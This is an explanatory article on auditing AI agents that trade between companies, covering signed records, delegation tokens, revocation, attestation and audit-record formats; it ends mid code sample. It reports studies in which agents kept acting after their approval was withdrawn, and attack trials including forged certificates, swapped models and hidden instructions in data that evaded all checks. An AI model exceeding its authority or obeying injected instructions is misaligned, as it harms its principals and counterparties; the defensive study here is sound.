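# Auditing AI agents that transact across organisations

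## Why one organisation's records cannot settle a dispute between two

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a language model, that plans and takes actions on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Most agents in business today write code, process documents or answer customers, but an agent can also buy from another company, negotiate with it or hand it work. That company, the counterparty, may have an agent of its own, and each side is the other's counterparty. When a deal between them goes wrong, an auditor, who need not trust either party, examines the evidence to establish what the two agents did.

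Companies already evaluate a model or system to find out whether it is fit for its purpose, and they monitor it in use so that staff can step in. An audit examines one past event. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes it as work done after the fact, in which an auditor proves what happened during an interaction, and leaves live enforcement out of scope. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. No working group there has adopted it.

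Good test results do not help much here, because an agent can pass every test and still make the purchase in dispute. Its settings do not help much either because, as Zhao (2026) observes in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a configuration shows only which actions were open to an agent, and finding out which ones it took requires a record of the run. The preprint takes its method from financial auditing. The auditor starts from a claim and, before reaching any verdict, fixes the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes each one, and the rule for deciding. The auditor then finds the claim supported, contradicted or undecidable, and names the missing record if it is undecidable.

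Zhao constructed a case to teach the method, in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent emails a press address after someone clicks "confirm" in its chat window. The mail gateway logs the delivery, but the server that issues permissions has no record of an approval covering the email, so the claim fails, provided that server's log is complete. The auditor can reach this conclusion because three separate systems wrote the records and one firm could hand over all three. In a dispute between two companies, no single party can hand over all the records.

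### A purchase above the limit

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes a purchase of this kind. A company sends a procurement agent into an online marketplace to buy server hardware from suppliers' selling agents. The agent may spend up to $20,000. Maintenance problems stretch the negotiation over several days, during which the company realises that it meant to authorise only $10,000. It lowers the limit in its access-management system, the software that records who may do what. But the agent checked its authority only once, at the start, and it closes the deal above the new limit. The report gives no price, so this section uses an illustrative figure of $14,000, which is between the two limits.

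Reid and colleagues attribute the unauthorised deal to an error in how the buyer implemented its access system. They know the cause because they invented the scenario, but the supplier has only the buyer's word for it. The supplier may already have allocated the stock, and it now faces a customer who wants to get out of the deal, citing a limit that nobody mentioned during the negotiation. Suppose the buyer had never lowered the limit, and server prices fell the day after the deal. By backdating one entry in its own access system, it could produce exactly the same file, and no outsider could tell from that file whether the buyer was honest.

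What each participant needs to know, and what each already has, can be set side by side:

| | Needs to know | Has in its own records | Must get from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Which terms its agent accepted, and whether it did so after the cut | The history of the limit; its own agent's log | What the supplier's agent sent and received, and when |
| Supplier | Whether the agent acted for the buyer, and whether it had authority for $14,000 when it accepted | The messages that reached it; its own agent's log | The limit, and the time of the change |
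| Auditor | Whether both sets of records describe the same deal, whether the cut preceded the acceptance, and whether anything is missing | Nothing | Everything |

The order of the cut and the acceptance matters most to the buyer's case, but it is hard to establish. In *Building Trust in Autonomous Commerce*, Srivastava (2026) points out that nobody can reliably order events from two platforms without trusting at least one platform's timestamps. Srivastava, an independent researcher who has built and timed a prototype of a shared event timeline, starts from a $500,000 purchase that the supplier disowns two days later. Each party has its own logs, and either set may be incomplete or altered, so a regulator who asks for the full trail cannot check it without trusting at least one party.

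Disputes between two agents are still mostly hypothetical. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026 and found that companies rarely connect agents to one another deliberately, even internally. Pactum's agents negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, for instance, but people negotiate on the suppliers' side. These consultations are better evidence than the claim by Grannis (2026), in *Your agents are leaving the building*, that enterprise agents already collaborate with those of partners and suppliers. That post comes from Google Cloud, which sells the technology, and names no pair of companies whose agents trade with each other. The consultations covered only a small sample, though, and the market is changing fast. Agents do already act on one side of some deals. Since January 2026, Mastercard has let some Australian cardholders authorise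 an agent to complete purchases.

### Three tiers of governance, and the broken chain

How much an auditor can rely on depends on what the two companies agreed before the dispute. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that binds any two agents in an interaction.

- *Singular governance.* One organisation deploys every agent. If the buyer and the supplier were divisions of the same company, head office could order both to produce their logs and could look up who was responsible for each agent.
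- *Federated governance.* Several organisations deploy agents under a shared framework, which they negotiate among themselves or which a mediator sets. The framework has a contractual part (obligations, liability, how to resolve disputes) and a technical part (message formats, shared identity systems). The marketplace purchase belongs here. Each company governs its own agents, and the framework governs what passes between them.
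- *Open environments.* No common framework exists and nobody vouches for anybody. The buyer's agent might find its supplier on the open web. Reid and colleagues advise treating every such counterparty as possibly hostile, partly because an agent without a fixed identity can break a deal and come back under another name.

A company can move from one tier to the next without deciding to. If it builds a service for human customers and a customer sends an agent instead, the system now includes an outside agent that the company's internal controls do not cover.

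When a deal involves two organisations, the auditor faces what Reid and colleagues call a broken attribution chain. Each organisation logs its own agents, and nobody can join the two logs to reconstruct what happened. This can happen even when both sides act in good faith. The buyer may file the negotiation under a requisition number and the supplier under a quote number, with nothing to connect the two. The name that one company gives its agent may mean nothing in the other's system. Reid and colleagues also warn that a field labelled "authorised" can have a different working meaning on each side. To the buyer it might mean "within the current limit", and to the supplier "accepted by the buyer's agent". Both logs could then be accurate and complete, and still disagree about whether the purchase was authorised.

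Fault is harder to trace when a transaction passes through more organisations' agents. Kühlewind and Birkholz imagine a traveller who asks an agent for a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Without records that link the request to the booking, the traveller cannot tell which of the three agents was at fault, or whom to ask for a refund.

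To repair the chain, Reid and colleagues propose that a shared framework provide an identity system that ties every agent to a principal, a log that participants can check for tampering, and records that each participant signs for its own part of the work. They offer these as options for organisations to consider, not as a tested system.

### Whom the auditor may believe

Combining the buyer's and supplier's logs still proves little if one of them has falsified its own. A cautious auditor assumes that either party may alter, omit or invent records.

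The agent cannot be trusted either, because its behaviour is what is being audited. Kühlewind and Birkholz argue that an agent's records of itself can provide useful data about how it runs, but cannot alone give a third party proof that the agent's operator is unable to deny. Their design therefore has the service that receives a request make its own record of the request as it arrived, not as the agent reported it. They only partly trust the store that holds the records, and use the services' records to corroborate it. They acknowledge that the design fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if everyone involved colludes.

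Omission is harder to catch than alteration. Zhao takes from auditing standards the distinction between occurrence (the recorded events took place) and completeness (every event was recorded). Checking the entries in a log cannot establish completeness. Suppose the buyer's agent did tell the supplier's agent on the third day that its limit had changed, and the supplier deleted the message. If the buyer's agent kept no copy, the auditor will not know there is a message to ask for. *Notarized Agents* (2026), a preprint, proposes that the services an agent calls should issue receipts for the agent's owner to read. But an owner who finds no receipts still cannot tell whether the agent did nothing or acted where nobody issues them. A service colluding with the agent's operator can also issue a false receipt that looks valid on its own.

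The auditor also examines the transaction after it has happened. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026), another preprint, assumes a reviewer who has only the preserved evidence and cannot contact the systems that produced it. Each kind of evidence then supports a limited claim. Proof that a log contains the buyer's acceptance supports the claim that the log's operator committed to that entry, but it does not show that the supplier received the acceptance. The auditor can show that only if somebody kept a signed receipt.

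The buyer and the supplier each want non-repudiation from the other, meaning that the other side cannot later deny what it did. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026), a preprint mainly about research papers, gives the most exact definition for agents. Under that definition, after a session, no party, including the agent and its operator, can deny that an action occurred, alter its content or change its place in the sequence without a checker detecting it. For the purchase, this would establish that the acceptance occurred, that the figure was $14,000 and where the acceptance came in the negotiation. It would not establish the time of the cut unless the same record also covered the buyer's access system, which is outside the negotiation.

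### Hashes, signatures and keys

The definition leaves the mechanism open, but most proposals use the same two tools.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a different one. Srivastava's prototype uses SHA-256, a common function that produces a 256-bit hash, and applies it to each event's transaction number, type, participant and timestamp, together with a hash of the full content. Two companies can then check that they hold the same document by comparing hashes, without sending the document again.

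A digital signature shows whose private key was used to sign a message. The signer keeps this key secret and publishes a mathematically linked public key. Only the private key can produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it.

An example with small numbers shows how this works. Here the "hash" of a price is the remainder after dividing it by 53, so 14,000 has the hash 8. The buyer's agent has the private key 7 and the public key 3, and both keys work with the number 55. To sign, the agent raises 8 to the 7th power, which is 2,097,152, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 55, which is 2. It sends the supplier "14,000, signature 2". The supplier raises 2 to the 3rd power, divides by 55 and gets a remainder of 8, the same as the hash of 14,000, so the signature is valid. If the supplier later changes the price to 15,000, the hash becomes 1 but the signature still yields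 8, and anyone can see the mismatch. The buyer cannot plausibly deny having signed for 14,000, because nobody else has its private key.

Numbers this small give no security. A price of 14,053 has the same hash, and anyone who notices that 55 is 5 times 11 can work out the private key. Real systems use numbers so large that no known method can find a second value with the same hash, or work out the private key, in a practical time. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), a preprint on signed records of policy decisions, cautions that even a real hash does not hide a value that is easy to guess. Someone who holds only the hash of a price can hash every whole-dollar figure up to $20,000 and see which one matches.

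A valid signature on the acceptance would settle the price, but not whether the agent still had authority to pay it. Reid and colleagues point out that signing a record commits a participant to its accuracy but does not prove that the action happened.

Signed logs have a related weakness. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), also a preprint, describes a design in which two organisations share only their public keys, and the one that receives a request records each action it allows in its own log. The organisation signs every entry, and each entry includes the hash of the one before it, so an outsider who edits an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. The preprint claims non-repudiation only as long as nobody has stolen the signing key, but an organisation that wants to cheat already has its own key. If the buyer kept its history of spending limits in such a log, it could backdate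 the cut, recompute every later hash and sign the whole log again, and the new version would pass all the checks that the old one passed. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* explicitly offers no defence against someone who replaces the code, keys, logs and checking software together. Zhao proposes testing a log against a checkpoint, which is a snapshot of the log's state that another party holds. This would expose the backdated limit only if someone outside the buyer's control had a snapshot from before the dispute began.

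## Verifying an agent's identity, authority and software

A valid signature on the $14,000 acceptance shows that somebody used a particular private key. The supplier also has to know that the key belongs to an agent of the buyer, that the buyer allowed this agent to spend the money and, in some deals, that the agent was running the software the buyer claims. An auditor faces the same questions months later, when the agent may no longer exist. Each question needs its own evidence, and a design can provide strong evidence for one and none for the others.

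### Identity: from a key to a company

A public key is a long number that anyone can generate, so it does not identify an agent by itself. To link the key to an agent, an issuer that the supplier trusts signs a credential, a short statement that the key belongs to the buyer's procurement agent until a given time. The agent sends the credential with its messages and signs each message with the matching private key. The supplier's verification software (the verifier) checks the issuer's signature on the credential and then the agent's signature on the message.

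Many credentials on the web lack that second signature. They are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, so if an agent leaks one into a log, anyone who can read the log can use it. A credential bound to a key is useless to a thief who lacks the private key. DPoP, an internet standard from 2023, puts a hash of the agent's public key into the token and requires a fresh signature over the address, method and time of every request. Kühlewind and Birkholz include it among the building blocks of their audit architecture.

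Issuers also make credentials expire quickly, often within hours or minutes, so that a stolen key soon stops being useful. This suits software that starts and stops many times a day, but it makes auditing harder because, by the time of a dispute, the credential has expired and the issuer may have replaced its own key. The auditor therefore needs someone to have kept the credential, the issuer's public key from the day of the transaction, and evidence that nobody had cancelled the credential by then.

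A single company usually has one issuer that everyone inside it accepts. Two companies can either accept a third party's issuer, such as the marketplace's, or accept each other's. A shared issuer is simpler to run, but anyone who breaks into it can impersonate every participant.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* has the companies accept each other's. Each organisation runs its own certificate authority and swaps public keys with its partners. An agent's identifier is the SHA-256 hash of its public key, so an impostor cannot simply pick somebody else's. The certificate ties that identifier to an organisation and a role. When a request arrives, the receiving organisation's software checks that

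- a partner's authority signed the certificate,
- the identifier matches the key that signed the request,
- the certificate is in date and nobody has revoked it, and
- the authority that issued it belongs to the organisation named in it.

Without the last rule, any partner could issue certificates for the buyer's agents and the supplier would accept them.

In their preprint, Viet Nguyen and Mohammad Husain tested the design in a simulated federation of eight organisations, each with the same five university offices. Their attack trials used two of the eight. They devised 14 attacks and switched on the checks one group at a time, running most attacks 75 times at each stage, across five language models. A panel of five models judged whether each attack had failed. The table gives a selection.

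| Attack | Stopped without the check | Stopped with it |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no credential asks for a student's grades | 20% | 100% |
| Certificate from an issuer outside the federation | 56% | 100% |
| Expired certificate | 54% | 100% |
| One partner's authority issues a certificate in another's name | 75% | 100% |
| Different model swapped in behind the same certificate | 0% | 100% |
| Agent's standing instructions altered | 27% | 100% |
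| One organisation tells another to change its records | 16% | 71% |
| Hidden instructions in data that the agent reads | 51% (no checks) | 52% (all checks) |

The first column is above zero in most rows because the models themselves sometimes refused. How often they refused varied widely between models, which is a good argument for doing these checks in ordinary code. The 100% figures mostly confirm only that the code works, since a comparison of dates will always refuse an expired certificate if it runs. The preprint's headline figure, a rise from 43% to 84% of attacks stopped, depends on which attacks were included. Three of them were only partly run, and Nguyen and Husain filled in the remaining stages by reasoning. For the other 11, the rise was from 40% to 80%. Four of the five judges were also among the models under test.

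The checks took about 174 microseconds per request, and ordinary tasks succeeded about as often with them (92%) as without (91%). But the whole federation ran inside one program, so no certificate crossed a network, and nobody measured how quickly news of a revoked certificate would reach the other partners. Exchanging keys in pairs also becomes laborious as the federation grows. Eight organisations need 28 exchanges and a hundred need 4,950, unless somebody maintains a shared list. The preprint leaves how members find one another to future work.

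Even with a flawless version, the supplier would learn only that the key has the buyer's authority, because the buyer can issue any certificate it likes in its own name. This limitation matters little to the supplier, whose main worry is that the buyer will disown the agent.

### Authority: following the grant down the chain

Knowing whose agent it is does not tell the supplier what the agent may do. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, proposed extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols with which people already let a calendar application read their flight bookings. They want an outsider to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, on whose behalf the agent acts, and that the agent has the permissions it needs. Their paper is a design, and it covers mainly the start of the delegation chain, the ordered list of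 who passed authority to whom. With later hops added from existing standards, the server purchase would go like this:

1. *The grant.* A manager at the buyer logs in to an identity provider and registers the agent there. One token now describes the manager and another describes the agent. The manager signs a third, the delegation token, which contains hashes of the other two, the scope (server hardware, up to $20,000), an expiry date, and an address where others can check for cancellation. The hashes prevent anyone from attaching the grant to a different agent.
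2. *Token exchange.* The marketplace may not accept tokens from the buyer's own system. Under an internet standard of 2020, RFC 8693, the agent can hand its tokens to an authorisation server and receive a new one made out for the marketplace. The new token names the manager as the subject and the agent as the current actor.
3. *Narrowing.* The procurement agent engages a delivery agent to book the freight. It passes on authority for freight only, up to $500. The delivery agent exchanges tokens in turn, and the server records it as the current actor, with the procurement agent nested inside as an earlier one.
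4. *Expiry or revocation.* The tokens lapse on their expiry dates, or the manager cancels them sooner. An issuer can publish cancellations as a status list, a long string of bits in which each token has its own position. The verifier downloads the list and looks up the bit.

The nested names give an auditor only limited evidence of which agents acted earlier. RFC 8693 treats earlier actors as information only, and requires services to base their decisions on the subject and the current actor. The earlier agents have not signed anything in the final token. The authorisation server attests to the history, so an auditor who doubts the server also needs the earlier tokens.

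Either server policy or the token format can enforce the narrowing of permissions. If the format enforces it, each holder can add restrictions to a token before passing it on, but cannot remove any without making the token cryptographically invalid. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that such a format stops later holders from expanding the permission, but a language model may still have chosen the original scope. If a procurement agent passes on authority to spend $5,000 when $500 would be enough, a verifier cannot detect any violation.

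Limiting each token does not limit the total. An agent with a $20,000 limit could give two helpers tokens for $15,000 each, which together would allow $30,000 of spending. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe the same fault in ordinary payments, where two simultaneous requests are checked against the same balance and together exceed a limit that neither exceeds alone. They propose reserving each amount in the budget before authorising the payment. This white paper is from ChainIT, which has a payment product to sell, and it illustrates the design with a scenario rather than test results.

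Someone also has to write the grant in terms that a verifier can apply. South and colleagues recommend structured limits on resources, which ordinary software can enforce. For example, software can check a purchase against a $20,000 cap or a list of approved suppliers. They consider plain-language instructions to the agent, such as "Don't overpay", too unreliable to serve as a control on their own. They suggest that a model translate such instructions into formal rules, which a person then reviews.

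### Signed purchase authorisations

Payment companies have applied the same idea to individual purchases. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, uses signed statements called mandates. When the shopper is present, the merchant signs a cart listing the items and the price, and the shopper approves it with a key on their own device. When the shopper is away, the agent buys under an intent mandate that the shopper signed beforehand, with conditions such as a price ceiling and a deadline. The card network and the card's issuer learn from a separate payment mandate that an agent took part. The merchant can check that nobody has changed the cart and that the shopper's key approved it or, if the shopper was away, that the purchase meets the conditions.

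Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google, in March 2026. It links the shopper's identity, their instructions and the resulting transaction in one signed record. The format allows selective disclosure, because not everyone should see the whole record. The signer adds a random number to each field, hashes it, and signs the hashes. The holder later reveals only some of the fields, and the recipient hashes those again to confirm that they belong to the signed record. The random numbers prevent an outsider from guessing a price from its hash. A merchant can confirm that an order fits the shopper's instructions without seeing details meant for the bank.

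Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, covers an earlier step, in which a merchant checks whether an automated visitor to its website is an approved shopping agent or some other bot. The agent signs its web request with a registered key. The merchant looks up the public key and checks that the signature is recent, covers the merchant's address and has not been used before. Because the agent signs rather than the shopper, the signature is good evidence of which agent made the request but weaker evidence of what the shopper wanted.

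All three specifications are designed mainly for shoppers and card payments. A server order negotiated over several days and perhaps paid by invoice differs from that, but the same pattern would still apply. The buyer's manager would sign the spending ceiling, and the supplier would sign the quote. These signatures would have made no difference in the running example, because the manager really had authorised $20,000.

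### Why a valid credential would not have stopped the purchase

Suppose the buyer and the supplier have all of this in place. On the first day, the agent presents a credential from a recognised issuer and a delegation token for up to $20,000. The manager later cuts the limit, but the token does not change. When the agent accepts at $14,000, the supplier's verifier approves the deal because the signature is valid, the token has not expired and the price is below the token's ceiling. Blackburn and colleagues note that, in general, an agent can produce a valid signature after its sponsor's authority has changed.

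*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this authorisation decay and observes that token expiry solves only part of it, since a token can outlive the task or instruction behind it. The timing of checks matters. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes checking when a workflow starts, each time it retrieves data, and before it returns results. The buyer's agent checked only at the start. Short expiry, revocation lists and a fresh check at commitment would each have narrowed the gap, by different amounts.

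**Short expiry** makes the agent renew its token often. If tokens last 15 minutes and the issuer checks the current limit at each renewal, the agent can use an old limit for at most 15 minutes after it is cut. That would very likely have been enough for a negotiation lasting days. Short expiry works less well for fast agents. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* cites an analysis by Parakhin (2026) in which the number of unauthorised operations grows with the agent's speed multiplied by the token's lifetime. An agent that makes ten calls a second could make 9,000 in 15 minutes. Parakhin proposes instead that a permission lapse after a fixed number of uses, which caps unauthorised operations however fast the agent is.

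**Revocation** can be quicker, but it requires both the buyer and the supplier to act. Lowering a limit in an access system does not cancel a token already in circulation, so the buyer would have to revoke the old token and issue a new one. The supplier would then have to check a recent copy of the revocation list.

Even prompt revocation may miss work that is already under way. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a case where a controller cancels a task, revokes its token and sees the process exit, but a message the task left in another provider's queue still completes the action. In the running example, that message could be an acceptance waiting in the marketplace's queue. Zhu and Wang propose that every service able to complete an action set up a fence, after which it refuses anything that relies on the old authority, and sign a statement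 of what it accepted before the fence. If a service cannot supply the evidence, the result is "indeterminate", and a timeout never counts as a successful shutdown. In their small test suite, which involved no outside providers, the late action went through in the runs that only cancelled the task or only stopped new grants, and failed in the runs with fences.

Revoking too much authority is also a fault. If two departments have each authorised a shared agent, withdrawing one department's grant should leave the other's intact. Zhu and Wang design for this case too.

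**Re-checking at commitment** addresses the error most directly. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, requires at least one complete and current justification for the exact action at the moment it takes effect. The approval must still be valid, the facts it was based on must still be true, and it must name the exact order and price. All the parts must come from the same justification, because a current approval for one version of an order and up-to-date facts about another can look complete together even though nobody approved the combination.

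The limit must also still hold at the moment the purchase is recorded. If the software checks the limit and records the purchase a moment later, the manager can lower the limit in between. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) therefore requires the check and the write to form a single indivisible step. A single database can do this with a lock. In a deal between two companies, the limit is in the buyer's system and the sale is in the supplier's, so no single lock covers both.

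Santos-Grueiro proposes a reservation, in which the buyer's approval service checks the current limit and issues a short-lived, single-use permit for the exact order. The supplier's system uses up the permit in the same step that records the sale. This leaves a gap, because a permit already issued stays valid until it expires, even if the buyer changes its mind. If the permit lasts 60 seconds and each company's clock is within one second of the true time, the approval can be at most 62 seconds out of date. Closing the gap completely would require permits that the buyer can recall, or a commitment that both systems make together.

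| When the authority is checked | The $14,000 acceptance, after the cut | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at the start | Goes through | The rest of the negotiation |
| At each renewal of a short-lived token | Refused once the old token lapses | The token's lifetime |
| Against a revocation list | Refused if the buyer revoked the token and the supplier has a fresh list | Delay in publishing and fetching; work already queued |
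| At commitment, with a reservation | Refused, unless a permit from before the cut is still in date | The permit's lifetime plus clock error |

A capable agent may not check again by itself whether it is still authorised to act. Santos-Grueiro tested five models on 18 tasks, with instructions that allowed a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. During each task, the owner withdrew the approval or altered something it depended on. When the agents were not told, GPT-5.6 Sol completed an unauthorised change in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. Some of those failures were unavoidable because the agent had no way of finding out. When a notice arrived in time, GPT-5.6 Sol made one unauthorised change and Claude Sonnet 5.5 made none. In another condition, the agents had a tool for looking up the current status. GPT-5.6 Sol used it after the owner had acted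 in 34 of 36 runs and made only two unauthorised changes, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 used it in 12 and made 22. The buyer's agent could similarly have looked up its limit, but did not.

Enforcing the rule in the service removed the problem, but that result was guaranteed because the service and the scorer applied the same rule. The more useful finding is that the extra check added less than a millisecond on average to an operation of about 50 milliseconds. The measurement comes from a prototype running on one researcher's desktop and cloud machines. Two companies with separate access systems would also have to agree on what an approval contains.

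The fault has already appeared in products. Santos-Grueiro found 17 published security advisories for since-repaired flaws in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In each case, an approval failed to cover what the software did. In five, the approval had remained in force after a change, such as a rewritten script or a stricter policy. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the software did something the approval did not cover.

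Reid and colleagues recommend a simpler version for the server purchase, in which the buyer's agent asks a person to confirm before it closes the deal, and the marketplace allows a cooling-off period in case the agent fails to ask. But South and colleagues warn of prompt fatigue, in which people who face frequent requests approve them without reading. It seems sensible to let software compare the price with the current limit every time, and to call the manager only when the comparison fails or the sum is large.

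A reservation would also help with the dispute. The supplier would hold a permit for $14,000, signed by the buyer's own approval service at the time of the deal, and would still have it if someone backdated the limit.

### Software: what was running behind the key

An agent can have valid identity and authority while running unexpected software. In the ATI tests, Nguyen and Husain quietly replaced an agent's model with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The key and certificate stayed the same, the substitute did the job, and nothing stopped it in any trial until the software compared the running model with the approved one.

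In that experiment each organisation checked its own agents. Nguyen and Husain have released a package that lets the other organisation check them too. The buyer's certificate authority records the approved model, the approved tools and a hash of the standing instructions in the agent's token. With every request, the machine running the agent signs a report of what it is running, and the supplier compares this report with the token. This would expose an unauthorised change if the machine reports accurately, but a dishonest buyer could have its machine sign a false report. The published results come from the simulation and don't measure the package's performance.

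**Remote attestation** tries to remove the buyer's control over the report by having hardware sign it. The Internet Engineering Task Force's RFC 9334 (Birkholz et al., 2023) sets out the general scheme. As the machine starts, a protected component hashes each piece of software the machine loads. The verifier sends a random number, and the component signs it together with the hashes, using a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. The verifier then checks the certificate, confirms that the random number is the one it sent so that an old report can't be reused, and compares the hashes with those of the approved versions. The supplier can run the verifier itself or accept a signed result from one it trusts.

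Attestation establishes which software a genuine chip had loaded at a given time, but not whether that software is any good. It also doesn't cover a model on somebody else's server, where many agents' models run, unless the model's provider attests its machines too. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues, in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (2024), found that running the processor in its protected mode slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%.

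The hardware is less dependable than the mathematics of signatures. In 2025 several academic groups showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the memory protection of widely used chips and, in some cases, obtain keys that underpin attestation. Someone with such a key could produce a convincing report about software that never ran. Whoever operates the buyer's machine has physical access to it and may have a motive to forge a report, so attestation is stronger evidence when a cloud provider with no stake in the deal runs the machine. Researchers can also find a weakness in a chip after an auditor has begun relying on its reports, so the auditor needs to know which chip and firmware version produced each one.

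**Cryptographic proofs of inference** show that an output came from a particular model, without needing a trusted chip. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. This fixes the weights without revealing them. For each run, the provider then produces a proof that the output follows from those weights and a given input. The proof turns the model's arithmetic into equations between polynomials, which the verifier tests at random points. Two different polynomials agree at so few points that a false calculation has almost no chance of passing. The verifier can check the proof without seeing the weights or repeating the run.

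Proving an inference is slow, however. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang needed up to 15 minutes to prove one inference by a model with 13 billion parameters, although the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. At that rate, a negotiation with 40 model calls could take ten hours to prove, and the leading commercial models are probably far larger. For now, the method suits a single decisive step, such as accepting an offer, better than a whole negotiation.

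**Statistical checks** are easier to run but prove less. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin sent the same prompts to a commercial service and to a reference copy of the model it claimed to offer, then tested whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source. Of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the published weights. The method needs only ordinary access to the service and about ten answers per prompt. But its results cover only the period of testing, and the disputed negotiation may have taken place on another day. A provider that recognised the tester could also serve the correct model only during the test.

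*TOPLOC* (2025), a method from the company Prime Intellect, checks individual outputs. As the model writes, the provider stores a fingerprint of its internal values, about 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or word fragments. A checker with the same weights can later recompute the values and compare them with the fingerprint, allowing for small numerical differences between machines. This takes much less time than generating the text because the checker can process it all at once. Outsiders can't use the method if the provider keeps its weights secret.

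None of these methods checks the agent's judgement. The clearest evidence is the last row of the ATI table, where instructions hidden in the agent's data succeeded about as often with every check switched on as with none. An agent running the right model, with the right instructions and enough authority, can still pay $14,000 for servers worth $9,000, and the deal will pass every check.

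## Common formats for audit records

A credential check or a revoked token helps an auditor only if someone recorded it in a form that people outside the company can understand. Most companies log what their software does, but they write the logs for their own engineers. An entry in a buyer's log such as "order ok, 14000, limit check passed" makes sense to whoever wrote the program. The supplier's auditor would have to ask who placed the order, for whom, which limit the program checked and when. The buyer's staff could answer, but the auditor would then be relying on the buyer's word again.

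An audit record is a structured statement, signed by one participant, that an event took place. For a stranger to use it without asking anyone, it must contain seven things: the actor, the principal, the action, the time, the authority in force, the cause, and links to earlier records. In the server purchase, the procurement agent (actor) accepted a price of $14,000 (action) for the buyer (principal) at 15:30 on a Thursday (time), under a specific spending limit (authority), in reply to a specific offer (cause), in a negotiation that began on Monday (links).

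### Five properties of a usable set of records

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026, preprint) derives five properties from the verdict that an auditor has to reach. It argues that the verdict is incomplete or untrustworthy if any of them is missing.

- *Action recoverability.* The records contain enough detail to reconstruct each action that matters. A log that notes the acceptance but omits the price covers the action without making it recoverable.
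- *Lifecycle coverage.* The records include retries, refusals, approvals and handovers as well as the final success. If a control blocked the agent's first acceptance and a reworded one got through, an auditor who sees only the second will misjudge it.
- *Policy checkability.* Software can decide from the records alone whether the agent kept to a rule.
- *Responsibility attribution.* An auditor can follow the chain from the action back to the person or organisation that started it.
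- *Evidence integrity.* The records resist silent changes. Nian and colleagues use four levels: no protection, an append-only log, entries chained by hashes, and signed entries that outsiders can check.

Because of the third property, two companies have to choose the fields in their records before they trade. Nian and colleagues, like Zhao, allow for an undecidable result. They prove that a rule is always undecidable if it depends on a field that none of the relevant records contains, however many events the log holds, though they admit that this is not a deep result. For example, a rule may let an agent accept a price only within the limit in force at that moment. Nobody can settle the buyer's case from a log that has a million entries but no history of the limit, and nobody can reliably add that history after the dispute has begun.

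The second property is the hardest to measure, because an approval missing from the log may have been given but not recorded. Nian and colleagues suggest that software might mark the start and end of every phase, but they treat the problem as open. Their integrity scale should also be interpreted carefully in a dispute between companies, because a log can reach the top level with signatures from the company under suspicion.

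### Four types of record

The Internet-Draft by Kühlewind and Birkholz proposes four types of record.

An **interaction record** captures the prompts, answers, instructions, approvals and refusals exchanged between people and agents, and can also cover dialogue between two agents. An **action record** captures an agent's action on another system, at the boundary where it took effect. A **delegation record** shows who gave authority to whom, with its scope and conditions. Later participants may not remove or reorder earlier names in the delegation chain. An **authorization transition record** captures a change in what an agent may do, such as a first grant, a wider permission after an approval, a narrower one, a revocation or an expiry. It contains the old state, the new state, what triggered the change and who made it.

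The last type reflects a view of authority as something that changes while the agent works. An auditor who puts the transition records in order can reconstruct what the agent was allowed to do at any moment. For the server purchase, with invented dates and a few of the fields, the sequence might be:

| Record | Type | Time | Written by | Contents | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| int-1 | Interaction | Mon 14 Sept, 09:00 | Buyer's chat system | Manager asks the procurement agent to buy server hardware | None |
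| del-1 | Delegation | Mon 14 Sept, 09:01 | Buyer's access system | Manager lets the agent spend up to $20,000 | int-1 |
| int-2 | Interaction | Tue 15 Sept, 14:00 | Supplier's agent | Offer of servers for $14,000 | int-1 |
| auth-1 | Authorization transition | Wed 16 Sept, 11:00 | Buyer's access system | Limit falls from $20,000 to $10,000 | del-1 |
| act-1 | Action | Thu 17 Sept, 15:30 | Supplier's order system | Agent accepts $14,000 and presents a token for up to $20,000 | int-2 |

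The table leaves out the transition record that the draft would also provide for the original grant.

Only auth-1 exposes the reduced limit. The other four records tell a consistent story of an authorised purchase, because act-1 contains the authority that the agent presented, and its token still allowed $20,000. The draft lets software fill in this field from the token, so an action record can be perfectly accurate and still give an out-of-date limit. In the draft's style, the decisive record would look like this:

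```json
{
  "event_id": "auth-1",
  "trace_id": "servers-27",
  "parent_id": "del-1",
  "timestamp": "2026-09-16T11:00:00Z",
  "type": "authorization_transition",
  "previous_state": { "max_usd": 20000 },
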